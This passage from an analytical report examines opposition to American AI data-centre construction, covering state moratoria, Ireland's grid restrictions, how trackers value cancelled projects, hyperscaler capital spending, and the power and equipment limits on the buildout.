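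This seems to conflict with Data Center Watch's first-quarter summary, which says that Maine came "within one House vote" of a statewide ban. Both chambers passed the bill, so the phrase probably refers to a round of voting that the House still had to hold when the quarter ended in March, not to a defeat by a single vote. Even on that reading, it makes the ban sound closer than it was, because the bill also needed the governor's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

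Maine's 20 MW threshold would have caught much smaller sites than the Texas pause did. The ban would have blocked a 30 MW data centre, for example, which could still have connected in Texas in August. But Maine has far fewer large projects, so its ban would have removed little from the national buildout. It might have mattered mainly as a model for other states. Data Center Watch counted proposals for statewide moratoria in 14 states in the first quarter, and by August Jones Day counted at least 15 states that had introduced or considered moratoria or similar restrictions.

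If one state halts approvals, developers can turn to its neighbours. The city of Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2bn data centre across the state line in Hermantown, Minnesota, according to Data Center Watch's September briefing. Each new halt leaves developers fewer places to build and gives the remaining places more reason to protect themselves.

### A national halt

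In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt construction of new AI data centres across the United States. The halt would last until Congress passed laws to protect the public from dangerous AI, workers from losing their livelihoods, and communities from higher bills and environmental damage. Developers could still build abroad, so the bill would also restrict exports of AI chips to countries without similar protections.

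The halt would have no fixed end date. It would last until Congress agreed on protections that involve some of the most disputed questions in AI policy. Opponents of those protections would have some reason to compromise, since blocking them would keep construction stopped. But members of Congress who want no more data centres could prolong the halt by voting against the protections.

The bill has very little chance of becoming law soon. It lapses when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so its supporters would have to reintroduce it. Even in the new Democratic Congress, most bills will need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and President Trump could veto this one. Democrats also disagree about how far to go. Shapiro in Pennsylvania chose strict requirements for developers over a halt, and Mills vetoed a much narrower moratorium.

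### Ireland's experience since 2021

Ireland has restricted new data centre connections for long enough to show some of the results. In November 2021 its energy regulator told the grid companies to judge applications mainly on whether the site was in an area short of grid capacity, whether the data centre could supply its own power from generators or storage, and whether it could cut its demand when electricity was scarce. The regulator had considered and rejected a formal moratorium. But EirGrid, which runs the national transmission grid, then indicated that it was unlikely to connect new data centres around Dublin before 2028, and the industry treated this as a de facto moratorium.

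Data centres kept using more electricity, and their share of Ireland's metered consumption rose from 14% in 2021 to 22% in 2024. Companies that already had connection agreements went on building, and existing sites filled up with servers. The restrictions applied only to newcomers, so they had little visible effect on data centres' total use for at least three years.

The restrictions stopped some new projects. In August 2024 South Dublin County Council refused Google permission for another data centre at Grange Castle, partly because the grid had too little capacity. Like developers in Texas, others looked for a way round the restrictions and asked to connect to the gas network to generate their own electricity. In 2022 the government discouraged this by declaring that off-grid sites running mainly on fossil fuels would conflict with national policy. It is much harder to establish how much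 investment went to other countries, because companies rarely announce the sites they reject.

In December 2025 the regulator replaced the restrictions with conditions. A new data centre must provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, that matches the power its developer requests. It must also meet at least 80% of its annual demand with additional renewable electricity generated in Ireland, though it has several years to do so. Developers can apply again, but each project now needs something close to its own power station, which favours the largest companies.

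Ireland's halt was regional and lasted about four years, while the Texas pause was due to end after less than five months. If the Irish pattern held, even a long halt in Texas or New York would barely slow the growth of operating capacity before about 2029, because so many projects are already approved. It would first reduce applications and the number of new sites under construction.

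## How much construction has opposition stopped?

In the first nine months of 2026, developers and local authorities cancelled at least $260bn of planned American data centres after sustained local opposition, according to Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). Other trackers give much lower figures, partly because they count different things. All the trackers, including Heatmap, add up what developers planned to spend, which is probably far more than they would actually have spent.

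### Three trackers

Data Center Watch counts projects that opponents have blocked or delayed. Its owner, the consulting firm 10a Labs, helps clients judge political risks to large data centres. The firm's researchers search local news, government filings, petitions and social media.

Data Center Watch's first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, covers disputes up to March 2025 and defines "blocked" and "delayed". A project is blocked when an authority refuses a permit or the developer withdraws because of local opposition. It is delayed when opposition has disrupted its timetable but the developer is still seeking approval.

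The second category, delayed projects, is very broad. It includes the full value of a GI Partners project in Santa Clara, California, even though the city council granted the permit about five months after the planning commission refused it in March 2024. It also includes the full value of a $12bn proposal in Culpeper County, Virginia, that had been inactive for months when the report appeared.

Heatmap Pro, the market research service of the American energy and climate news site Heatmap, counts only cancellations. It finds them by continuously surveying officials, regulatory filings and local media, and for its October estimate it also used financial information. It looks for cancellations that follow sustained opposition, so its count may include some that would have happened anyway.

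Relae, the climate company formerly called Carbon Direct, runs the tracker behind Gutierrez's study of 46 projects. Gutierrez told Heatmap that his team looked for "a strong correlation" between opposition and a project's withdrawal. Such a correlation doesn't prove that opposition caused the withdrawal, because it would also appear if a developer withdrew after losing a customer during a protest.

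Relae's tracker isn't independent of the other two, because Gutierrez used both to find candidates. His study reports six cancellations in 2024, 25 in 2025 and more than 20 in early 2026, a total of at least 51, but his list has only 46 projects. The first two numbers match Heatmap Pro's, and he credits Heatmap Pro for them in his appendix, so the agreement on 2025 doesn't independently confirm that year's count.

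All three organisations sell research or advice about local opposition, so they benefit when developers take it seriously. That is a reason to check their methods, though it doesn't make their figures wrong.

### The figures by period

| Period | Data Center Watch: blocked or delayed | Heatmap Pro: cancelled | Relae: cancelled or stalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to March 2025 | 16 projects, $64bn | – | – |
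| April to June 2025 | 20 projects, $98bn | – | – |
| All of 2025 | 48 projects, $156bn | 25 projects, less than $130bn | – |
| January to March 2026 | 75 projects, $130bn | 20 projects, $41.7bn (first estimate) | – |
| April to June 2026 | 45 projects, $68bn | – | – |
| January to June 2026 | $198bn (sum of the two quarters) | About $130bn (October estimate) | – |
| July to September 2026 | – | About $130bn | 16 projects, $64bn |
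| January 2024 to mid-May 2026 | – | – | 46 projects, $137bn to $172bn |
| 2024 to September 2026 | – | – | $271bn |

Data Center Watch's *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE* gives the 2025 total as $156bn in one place and $152bn in another. Miquel Vila, Data Center Watch's analyst, gave Fortune (2026) the higher figure, along with the count of 48 projects.

*Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) gives Relae's total since 2024 as "$271 million", which must be a mistake for $271 billion. The rejected data centre in Peculiar, Missouri, would alone have cost $1.5bn, and Relae had already counted more than $170bn by mid-May. Adding $64bn for the third quarter brings the total to about $235bn. The remaining $35bn or so would have to come from the six weeks to the end of June and from revisions to older entries, which is plausible.

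Data Center Watch's total fell by almost half between the first and second quarters of 2026. A few very large projects can change these totals substantially. In Data Center Watch's first report, two projects accounted for $38.7bn of the $64bn. But the number of projects also fell, from 75 to 45, so project size doesn't fully explain the decline. The timing of state legislative sessions may explain part of it, since many legislatures meet early in the year and Data Center Watch cites their sessions as a source of uncertainty in the first quarter.

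The number of opposition groups also nearly stopped growing. It doubled to 833 in the first quarter, then rose only to 843 in the second, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Any spring slowdown in opposition was short, since Heatmap Pro found as much cancelled investment in the third quarter as in the whole first half.

Relae's third-quarter figures also suggest a change in how projects end. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that local governments formally refused seven of the 16 projects and banned four more through zoning, while developers withdrew the other five. Refusals and bans accounted for only ten of the earlier 46. Developers may have become less willing to withdraw before a vote, or councils may have become more willing to hold one. Sixteen projects are too few to establish a trend, but a zoning ban is harder to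 reverse than a withdrawal because the developer can't simply reapply.

The losses are concentrated in some regions. Carbon Direct's *Why AI data centers are being blocked* places $70bn of Relae's total up to May in the area served by the grid operator PJM. Nearly two-thirds of the total was in counties that voted for Trump in 2024.

### How often opponents win

At the end of 2025, Heatmap Pro had recorded 770 planned data centres, and local people were contesting at least 99 of them. About 40% of projects that face sustained opposition eventually fail, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026).

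Together these figures imply that opposition would stop about 40 of the 770, or roughly one in twenty. In October 2026 Heatmap estimated that about half of the projects that had met a local backlash during the year had failed. It also estimated that projects worth around $1tn faced sustained or meaningful opposition.

The failure rate cannot reliably be applied to the $1tn to predict $500bn of further cancellations, because larger projects may fail more or less often than smaller ones and the rate depends on how a contested project is defined. If Heatmap Pro tends to notice a dispute only once the local press covers it, its list will omit many projects whose opponents gave up early, and the true failure rate will be lower.

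TechSpot reports that the projects blocked or delayed in the second quarter were more than half of the large developments Data Center Watch began tracking in that period. A group that looks for disputes will often begin tracking a project because a dispute has started, so the share doesn't mean that opponents disrupted half of all new American data centres.

### Why the first-quarter figures differ threefold

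Data Center Watch reported that $130bn of projects were blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026, while Heatmap Pro's first estimate was $41.7bn of cancelled projects. Data Center Watch's total is higher because it covers 75 projects, worth an average of $1.7bn each, while Heatmap Pro's covers 20, worth an average of $2.1bn each.

Delayed projects probably explain most of the gap. If all 20 of Heatmap Pro's cancellations are also on Data Center Watch's list, at the same values, the other 55 projects are worth about $88bn and cancellations make up 32% of the total value. Blocked projects made up 28% in Data Center Watch's first report, the only one whose split between blocked and delayed is free to read. The two shares are close enough to suggest that the trackers covered much the same disputes.

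One tracker may also have found projects that the other missed, or assigned the same cancellation to a different quarter. *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026), from the Uptime Institute, a research and certification body for the industry, found only four cancellations in 2026 by late February and another four projects unlikely to go ahead. Unless cancellations rose sharply in March, the institute was applying a stricter test than Heatmap Pro or knew of fewer disputes.

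Heatmap Pro estimated in October that cancellations in the first half of the year totalled about $130bn, which complicates this explanation. If the first quarter's $41.7bn were still correct, the second quarter's total would be about $88bn. But Data Center Watch found only $68bn of projects blocked or delayed in that quarter, and cancelled projects should be part of that figure.

At least one of these figures must therefore be incomplete. Heatmap Pro may have later found more first-quarter cancellations, or put a value on some that previously had none. Data Center Watch may also have missed several large cancellations in the spring. Over the first half, Data Center Watch's total is only about one and a half times Heatmap Pro's, so the threefold gap may have been partly due to Heatmap Pro's early data.

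For the third quarter, Heatmap Pro found about $130bn of cancellations and Relae found $64bn. Delays can't explain this twofold gap. Relae's requirements for size, AI use and good public documentation would exclude many small projects, but those add little to a total in dollars, so the two probably also disagree about the value or cause of some large cancellations.

### The price of an unbuilt data centre

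None of the trackers has a record of what a cancelled data centre would have cost. The developer may have announced a budget, but only some budgets include the servers, a power plant or the land. A budget may also cover a whole campus that the developer plans to build in stages over many years.

Relae's method is the best documented. Gutierrez used the announced figure for 24 projects and the middle of an announced range for two. For six others he multiplied the planned power capacity by $12m per megawatt, and for four he multiplied the floor area by $1,750 per square foot. The other 11 had no usable figure and added nothing to the total. These groups add up to 47, so the project he seems to have counted twice is counted twice here too. The often-quoted "more than $170bn" is close to the top of his range of $137bn to $172bn.

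Relae's figure of $12m per megawatt is a rule of thumb for construction. Epoch AI's estimate for the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which includes the computing equipment, is about $32m per megawatt. The 25 projects that Heatmap Pro counted as cancelled in 2025 would have used at least 4.7 GW. The same projects would be worth $56bn at Relae's price and $150bn at Abilene's.

A single project can be valued in several ways. Amazon paid $39m for its land in Warrenton, Virginia, and didn't disclose the cost of the planned data centre. Data Center Watch listed the investment as undisclosed, while Relae estimated it at $385m by applying its rule to the floor area of 220,000 square feet. In Santa Clara, however, Data Center Watch used the $79m that GI Partners had paid for the property, which presumably leaves out most of the cost of building and equipping a four-story data centre.

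Missing budgets make the totals too low. According to Heatmap, only about 60% of data-centre projects disclose how much they plan to invest, and early proposals, which are the most likely to fail, do so less often. If the $260bn covers 60% of the cancelled projects and the rest had equally large budgets on average, the full total would be about $430bn. If their budgets were half as large on average, it would be nearly $350bn. The second assumption seems more realistic, since developers and politicians like to announce large sums.

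Power capacity would be a better measure than money for many purposes, because a megawatt means much the same thing in every project. But developers disclose capacity even less often. Only 15 of the 46 projects in Relae's study had a public capacity figure, and those 15 totaled about 8.2 GW.

### Projects that might not have been built

The largest overestimates come from assuming that every proposed project would be built. Developers routinely propose more projects than they expect to finish. Peter Freed, formerly Meta's director of energy strategy, told Heatmap that he expected only about 10% of the projects then under way to be completed, according to Gizmodo.

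If only a tenth of the $260bn of cancelled projects would otherwise have been built, the loss would be $26bn of data centres. Texas officials thought that projects accounting for about a third of the demand in the first batch of grid requests were likely to be built by 2032. If the same share applied to the cancelled projects, the loss would be nearly $90bn. The cancelled projects may have been more serious than average, because their developers had gone far enough to apply for permission and attract opponents. Some of the largest had a hyperscaler behind them, but others had no customer.

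Duplicate proposals also inflate the count of cancelled projects. A company that needs one 300-megawatt data centre might apply in three counties to be sure of getting permission somewhere. If two counties refuse and the third approves, a tracker would record two cancellations and 600 megawatts of lost capacity, even though the company would get the data centre it needed.

The developer Provident withdrew a $1.3bn proposal for a data centre in Chesterton, Indiana, in June 2024 after protests. In October it withdrew another in neighbouring Burns Harbor, intending to revise it. Data Center Watch lists the first as blocked and the second as delayed, although Provident may have been trying to find a site for the same data centre.

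Tract's proposed $14bn campus near Buckeye, Arizona, accounted for nearly 80% of the value of all blocked projects in Data Center Watch's first report. Tract withdrew the plan but within months announced a similar project elsewhere in the Buckeye area, with the mayor's support. Data Center Watch counts a similar proposal at a nearby site as a new project, so the original stayed on the blocked list. Without it, the total would fall from about $18bn to less than $4bn.

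Some developers withdraw a project and later propose a smaller one on the same land. In November 2024, DC Blox withdrew a $500m plan for up to 195,000 square feet of data-centre space near Richmond, Virginia. Three months later it announced a 65,000-square-foot version on a part of the site that didn't need rezoning. Opponents had cut the floor area by two-thirds, but Data Center Watch counted the whole $500m as blocked.

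The same thing happens in Relae's data. For a project in East Whiteland, Gutierrez based the value on the original plan for 1.7 million square feet, although a version with 1.5 million later advanced. At $1,750 per square foot, the original plan is worth about $3bn and the reduction only $350m. In Tucson, Arizona, Amazon left Project Blue after it met opposition in the city. The project went ahead under the county's authority but is still one of the 46.

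A revised project can still be a loss to its developer because it may open later, cost more or have less room to grow. But the project's full original value is a poor measure of that loss, and the trackers don't publish a better one.

### Mixed causes and missing cases

Developers rarely abandon a site for only one reason. Residents may be protesting while the utility warns of a long wait for power and a possible customer loses interest. Data Center Watch acknowledges in its first report that blaming delays on opposition alone "oversimplifies a complex landscape", but it still counts the full value of each project.

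Dividing a project's value between causes wouldn't solve the problem, because opposition stopped either the whole project or none of it, depending on whether the developer would have stayed without the protests. Only the developer knows that, and it may have reasons to hide the answer. It might blame residents because that is less embarrassing than admitting that no customer wanted the building, or blame the market to avoid encouraging protesters elsewhere.

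The trackers also miss some losses. A small dispute may never reach a newspaper or an online petition. Heatmap's total leaves out some projects stalled by statewide halts, including in Texas, and no tracker counts projects that companies never proposed.

Delays are the hardest losses to value. Data Center Watch counts the full value of a delayed project, while Heatmap Pro counts only cancelled projects. If a $2bn data centre opens a year late, its owner loses some revenue and may pay more for construction, but the loss would normally be much less than $2bn. A long delay can still end in cancellation.

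SemiAnalysis made a related complaint about forecasts that accept announcements at face value when it disputed the claim that half of the American data centres due in 2026 were late. Its forecast of what hyperscalers would build for themselves in North America by the end of that year had changed by only about 1% in six months. SemiAnalysis sells its data, so it has an interest in criticising rivals, but it reviews individual sites repeatedly.

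Many projects could be cancelled without changing the forecast for 2026, because most data centres due to open that year were already under construction. A council that refuses to rezone land in 2026 may be blocking a data centre that would not have opened until 2028 or later.

### Where "nearly $100bn" could have come from

Stenlund applies The Economist's figure for stopped projects to the United States. ZN.ua's summary, as reprinted by InternetUA, applies it to "various regions of the world" and adds lawsuits as a cause. Neither account identifies the dataset behind the figure or the period it covers.

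The closest figure is Data Center Watch's estimate that opponents blocked or delayed $98bn of projects between late March and June 2025. Egan, writing for the market research firm Industrial Info Resources, quotes Data Center Watch's count of 20 projects, and S&P Global rounded the value to $100bn.

But the $98bn figure covered a single quarter and was almost a year old when the leader appeared. Data Center Watch had since published a higher full-year total for 2025, and its $130bn estimate for early 2026 had already been reported when Fortune covered it on 16 June. A writer who wanted the latest estimate would have had no reason to choose $98bn.

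The other main candidate is Heatmap Pro's running total, which had passed $85bn by May 2026. It counted cancellations, which fits the word "stopped" better. Another $10bn or so in the following weeks would have brought it to nearly $100bn. That increase is plausible because Heatmap Pro later estimated that cancellations averaged more than $20bn a month in the first half of 2026. But there is no direct evidence that The Economist used an updated version of this total.

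Relae is a less likely source, because its study is dated 1 July, six days after the leader, and its total was much higher. The Economist could also have made its own calculation, for example by taking only the blocked projects from Data Center Watch's paid data. The available evidence does not show which source or method it used.

The claim's meaning depends on its source. If the figure was Data Center Watch's $98bn, much of that value was in projects that developers were still trying to build. Blocked projects made up 28% of the value in Data Center Watch's first report, and the same share of $98bn would be about $28bn. If the figure was Heatmap Pro's total, the projects had been cancelled, and by October it was far too low for 2026.

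Both candidates cover only the United States, which supports Stenlund's version over the Ukrainian one. In 2026 Data Center Watch began reporting on opposition in Europe, Australia and South Africa, according to TechSpot, but the totals in its quarterly reports are for American projects.

Publications can also easily lose the distinction between blocked and delayed projects when they repeat each other's figures. The headline of Uko (2026), *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects*, describes Data Center Watch's second-quarter total only as "blocked", although it includes delayed projects. If The Economist did start from the $98bn, the leader itself or the summaries of it could have dropped the word "delayed".

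## Has investment in AI fallen?

Companies have spent more on AI since The Economist's warning. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft put more than $210bn into capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and they have signalled further increases for 2027. Spending might have risen faster still without opposition to AI. Most of the data centres that residents fought in 2026 would have opened in 2028 or later, so little of the opposition's effect would be visible yet.

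### Company results

Fitzgerald collected the four companies' results and their spending guidance for the whole of 2026:

| Company | Capex, third quarter | Change in a year | 2026 guidance in January | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7bn | +118% | $200bn | $220bn | $220bn |
| Google | $51.4bn | +114% | $175–185bn | $195–205bn | $195–205bn |
| Meta | $34.9bn | +80% | $115–135bn | $130–145bn | $135–145bn |
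| Microsoft | about $45bn | about +30% | $140bn or more (estimate) | $175bn | $170bn |
| Total | over $210bn | +84% | $640bn or more | $720–745bn | $720–740bn |

Microsoft's third-quarter figures here are what remains after subtracting the other three companies from the total.

The four companies had spent over $515bn by the end of September. To meet their guidance, they would have to spend between $205bn and $225bn in the fourth quarter. Google would have to spend at least $63bn and Meta at least $49bn, both far above the records they set in the third quarter. If either company falls short, late deliveries would be a more likely reason than public opposition.

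The only cut came from Microsoft, which lowered its spending guidance by $5bn, or about 3%, because of delayed "third party capacity deliveries", meaning outside suppliers were late in handing over computing capacity. The delay mostly moves spending into a later year rather than removing it. Microsoft's explanation doesn't cover why the suppliers were late, and residents could have contributed to the delays at some sites.

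Ordinary construction problems can make a supplier late, though. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) describes a New Jersey data centre that the developer DataOne was building for the cloud company Nebius. DataOne planned to finish the first 50 megawatts in four months, but it took 10 or 11, which was still fast for the industry. None of the delays described involved protesters; some suppliers delivered late, and the cooling and electrical systems took much longer to install than the walls and roof.

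Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend $1tn between them in 2027 unless AI is deliberately slowed down. The rating agency Moody's is slightly more cautious. According to Fortune (2026), it expects six companies, the same four plus Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, to spend about $785bn in 2026 and nearly $1tn in 2027.

A lack of financing could limit spending before protests do. As of October, the four companies' combined free cash flow over the previous twelve months was $62bn, down 70% from a year earlier. In the third quarter, free cash flow was negative for Amazon, Google and Meta. If growth in capital spending slows in 2027, lenders' caution will be at least as plausible an explanation as the backlash.

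Capex also leaves out some spending on data centres. Meta owns only 20% of two projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41bn in total. Its share is about $8bn, other investors pay for the rest, and Meta starts paying rent in 2028 and 2029. But higher memory-chip prices raise capex without adding any computing capacity. So the 84% rise in capex doesn't mean that the companies added 84% more capacity.

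### Construction

American construction spending is a useful check because it leaves out chips and doesn't depend on technology companies' own accounts. Spending on data centres reached an annual rate of $105.2bn in October 2026, 94% more than a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Data-Center Construction Spending Reaches Record Annualized $105.2 Billion* (2026). The rate at the start of the year was about $55bn.

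*Construction of data centers booms, as does opposition* (Juriga and Ray, 2026) cites Census Bureau data showing that data-centre construction grew by just over 32% in 2025, while American construction as a whole shrank by more than 1%. Growth therefore sped up while opposition was spreading, though some of the latest increase may come from higher prices for labour and materials.

Construction starts give an earlier signal than spending, because a builder spends most of the money after work begins. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) reports that American hyperscalers were starting more data-centre capacity each quarter than ever before, though two companies accounted for much of the increase. It gives a figure of 60 GW under construction and forecasts that the world will add more than 50 GW in 2027. The investor Brad Gerstner's guess of about 25 GW for that year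 looks too low, since satellite images show more than 24 GW at an advanced stage at just 40 sites, all due in 2027.

All three writers work for SemiAnalysis, which sells these forecasts and mocks people who doubt them. Another market research firm, Industrial Info Resources, agrees about the direction. Its *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* acknowledges delays, cancellations and moratoria but finds that starts are still rising quickly. The firm was tracking $160bn of American projects due to start in the fourth quarter alone, according to its *Data Centers Drive Billions in U.S. Q4 Kickoffs*. Some of those planned starts will slip.

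The clearest sign of a slowdown is that developers added 25 GW to their plans in the last quarter of 2025, half as much as in the previous quarter, according to a Wood Mackenzie analysis that Munis (2026) describes in Fortune. Local opposition ought to affect new plans first. But this drop covers only one quarter, months before The Economist's leader, and 25 GW is still more than SemiAnalysis expected the whole country to build in 2026.

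### Why $260bn of cancellations is not a third of the buildout

Opponents stopped much less than a third of AI investment. Heatmap's estimate of $260bn in cancelled projects is about a third of the $785bn that Moody's expects six companies to spend in 2026, but the two figures measure different things, so dividing one by the other doesn't give the share of investment that was stopped.

Capex covers one year, whereas a project's budget can cover a decade of building. In 2026 the firm behind the construction-start figures was tracking 3,146 American projects, worth about $3tn in total and due to begin between January 2026 and December 2030, according to Industrial Info Resources' *Data Centers Face 'Arc of Outrage,' But Consultant Has a Plan*. If developers would have spent the cancelled $260bn evenly over five years, the cancellations would amount to $52bn a year, or about 7% of the $785bn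 in capex.

Many of those projects would not have been built anyway. If a tenth to a third of them were realistic, as earlier estimates suggest, the loss falls to $5bn to $17bn a year, or 1% to 2% of the six companies' capex. Some developers also moved their plans to another site, which would reduce the loss further.

Capex also covers more than American data centres. Google spent about 65% of its third-quarter investment in technical infrastructure on servers and networking equipment, and 35% on data centres. About a third of Amazon's capex went to parts of the company other than its cloud business. Both companies also build abroad, where American councils have no authority. And a company whose data centre is blocked can put the servers somewhere else.

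A fairer comparison is between cancelled plans and all plans. Developers' plans in North America, mostly in the United States, exceed $5tn, according to Industrial Info Resources' *As Data Center Construction Plans Soar*. The $260bn in cancelled plans is about 5% of that. Both totals include many projects that were unlikely to be built, so the exaggerations partly cancel out, although different firms compiled the totals and their lists of projects won't match.

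Five per cent in nine months is not trivial, and a full year at that pace would remove about 7% of the plans. The losses would also accumulate. If budgets are spread evenly over five years, cancelling $260bn of projects removes $52bn of spending a year. But if opponents cancelled another $260bn every year, the annual loss would reach $260bn by the fifth year. These figures make no allowance for projects that were never realistic.

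### Power, equipment and chips

Many data centres run late, and most published figures on delays don't separate opposition from other causes. The best-known figure comes from the research firm Sightline Climate (2026), which found that 30% to 50% of the world's data-centre capacity due in 2026 was unlikely to open by the end of the year. The firm tracked 777 sites larger than 50 megawatts announced since 2024. About 140 of them, with a combined capacity of at least 16 gigawatts, were due in 2026.

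Latitude Media (2026) reports that only 5 GW of the 16 GW was under construction. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that up to 11 GW showed no sign of building work in February, although a data centre typically takes 12 to 18 months to build. Sightline blamed the delays on shortages of power and equipment as well as local opposition. Developers of a quarter of the 140 projects had not disclosed how they would get electricity. Delays were already common before the backlash grew, as 26% of the projects due in 2025 were late.

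In July, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) attributed the same conclusion to a firm called Currence. The figures are identical to Sightline's from the winter: 777 sites, 190 GW planned, 16 GW due in 2026 and 5 GW under construction. This is almost certainly the same research, so it isn't independent confirmation, and the 5 GW figure was probably out of date by July.

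SemiAnalysis disputes Sightline's finding. Knuhtsen and colleagues write that the two largest hyperscalers alone had more than 5 GW under construction for their own use in the United States. They argue that Sightline's list consists mainly of large, publicly announced projects, many from inexperienced developers, and that no one who knew the industry would have expected those projects in 2026. For example, one company announced a 5 GW "Data City" with its first 300 MW due that year, but satellite images show no building work.

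The two firms aren't counting the same projects. In *US Grid Constraints* (2026), Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues expected the United States to add 21 GW in 2026, more than Sightline had on its list for the whole world. Sightline's finding is better evidence of unreliable announcements than of delays to half the real buildout.

Electricity is the most serious of the physical limits. Morgan Stanley projects that American data centres will be 38 GW short of power between 2026 and 2028 unless developers find new sources, and some regions already have waits of five to seven years for a grid connection, Fortune reports. The grid can add only about 15 GW of dependable capacity a year, according to 李's Chinese news summary of SemiAnalysis's grid report, *SemiAnalysis：美国电网容量2027年或转负，AI数据中心被迫走向"自备电源"时代*. Factories and households also need some of that capacity.

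Transformers, gas turbines and circuit breakers take three to four years to arrive. Some utilities have promised a developer several hundred megawatts for 2027, then postponed delivery to 2029 or later, usually without having to pay compensation.

Local moratoria have delayed far less. SemiAnalysis attributed about 2.3 GW of likely delays to them in October, up from 1.5 GW in September. The Economist cited the October figure, according to a SemiAnalysis post reproduced by Tom's Hardware. So within four months of warning that criticism could stop projects, the newspaper was reporting that local bans had stopped very few.

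Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel think that memory and processor chips could replace buildings and power as the main constraint in 2027 or 2028. Losing a site would then matter less. A company that can get chips for ten data centres and has permission to build twelve can lose two sites and still use all its chips. Similarly, a council that takes six months to approve a site doesn't delay the project if the utility can't connect it for three years.

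Opposition and shortages can also make each other worse. The best documented example is Project Jupiter, a data center campus in New Mexico that STACK Infrastructure is developing for Oracle. Because getting power from the grid would take too long, the plan was to generate electricity on site at two separate gas plants. Under the plan, each plant would emit just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the threshold for much stricter rules. But state officials calculated that one could emit up to 521 tons and the other up to 388.

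After about 7,155 public comments, the state ordered a hearing and postponed its decision by three months. In April 2026 Oracle gave up on the turbines and applied to use fuel cells, which emit far less. The fuel cells still needed gas, and the State Land Office had already refused permission for the only planned pipeline's route across state land. Federal regulators then objected to a missing approval on historic sites, and in May they opened a full review.

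Knuhtsen and colleagues moved their forecast for the first power from 2027 to 2029, though in June Oracle was still telling investors to expect it in the first half of 2027. They call the pipeline the decisive problem but note that organised opponents slowed every step. A tracker of delays would have to attribute this one to either opposition or infrastructure, although with a quick grid connection there would have been no turbines or pipeline to oppose.

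### When the effect would appear

In November 2026, EconoTimes' *Later U.S. Data Center Plans Face Greater Regulatory Risk After 2027* (2026) reported that most projects due in 2027 were already progressing and that the risk was greater for 2028 and beyond. The article cites no source for this, but it most likely comes from *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (2026) by Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, which SemiAnalysis had published a week earlier. That analysis makes the same distinction between 2027 and 2028 and gives figures for it.

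In the 20 states with the most planned capacity, developers expected to open 33.8 GW in 2027, and about three-quarters of it was under construction by the start of November. For 2028, SemiAnalysis forecast 62.2 GW across the country, but builders had not started most of it. This is because more than four years can pass between buying the land for a data centre and opening it, and a council votes early in that period.

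A project under construction still faces some risk because it may need an air permit for its generators or permission to draw power. Texas stopped issuing both for a time. About another 8 GW of the 2027 total had not been started, and with build times of 12 to 18 months, even a short delay would push much of that into 2028. EconoTimes mentions a separate estimate that 10 to 15 GW of 2027 capacity was at risk of delay, so opposition could still affect 2027.

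Barkin and colleagues also calculated how much of the 2028 capacity depended on the November elections. If candidates who wanted a pause had won wherever they were running, their states would have contained about 30 GW of that capacity. If the less restrictive candidates had won, the figure would have been 5.7 GW.

Texas had the largest share, close to 30% of the national total for 2028, or about 18 GW. Gina Hinojosa, who won there, has promised another pause when she takes office in January. It would last more than four months if it ran until the legislature's regular session ends on 31 May, and seven or eight if it continued until new laws took effect in late summer.

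Suppose a freeze delayed every Texas project due in 2028 by six months, and their original opening dates were spread evenly over the year. The half due after June, about 9 GW, would open in 2029 instead. That would cut the national total for 2028 by about 15%, to 53 GW, still well above the 38 GW that SemiAnalysis expects in 2027. The real effect would probably be smaller, because some projects already have their permits.

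Construction in 2028 would fall below the 2027 level only if about 24 GW of the forecast construction did not go ahead. Opposition could block that much if several large states stopped issuing permits for a year. Otherwise it would only slow the growth of the buildout. Most of the forecast consists of buildings nobody has started, so it could be wrong by more than 24 GW for reasons unrelated to protests.

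### What a year's delay costs

The cost of a delay depends mostly on how much the owner has already bought. Epoch AI estimates that the one-gigawatt Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, costs $32bn to build and equip. If Google's split between buildings and equipment applied there, the buildings would cost about $11bn and the servers and networks about $21bn. Interest of 8% is a normal assumption for this kind of project.

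| When the year's delay happens | What it costs the owner | Rough amount |
|---|---|---|
| Before construction | Interest on the land, lawyers and staff | Small beside the other two |
| Buildings finished, no servers yet | Interest on $11bn | $0.9bn |
| Everything installed, no power | A year of the equipment's working life | $7.9bn |

The last amount is Epoch AI's $8.5bn estimate of the annual cost of a one-gigawatt site, minus the cost of the electricity that an idle site doesn't use. It still includes the cost of the chips, because they age even when they are switched off.

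Revenue is harder to estimate. *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2026) links 10 GW of SpaceX data centres to more than $300bn of revenue a year, or about $30bn per gigawatt. That would be three and a half times Epoch AI's estimate of the annual cost per gigawatt. Profits that high would attract competitors and bring prices down, so $30bn is best treated as an upper limit. An owner who only covered the costs would take in $8.5bn of revenue per gigawatt a year.

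If the delay comes before the owner buys servers, most of this revenue is postponed by a year, and the owner may get better chips for the same money. If it comes after the servers are installed, the owner can't recover the lost year and loses any profit it expected on top of the $7.9bn.

A zoning dispute therefore usually costs a developer far less than a delay by the utility or a state freeze on grid connections, either of which can leave finished buildings full of chips without power. The loss to society can be larger than the developer's, since the data centre's users have to wait too.

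### How investors treat the risk

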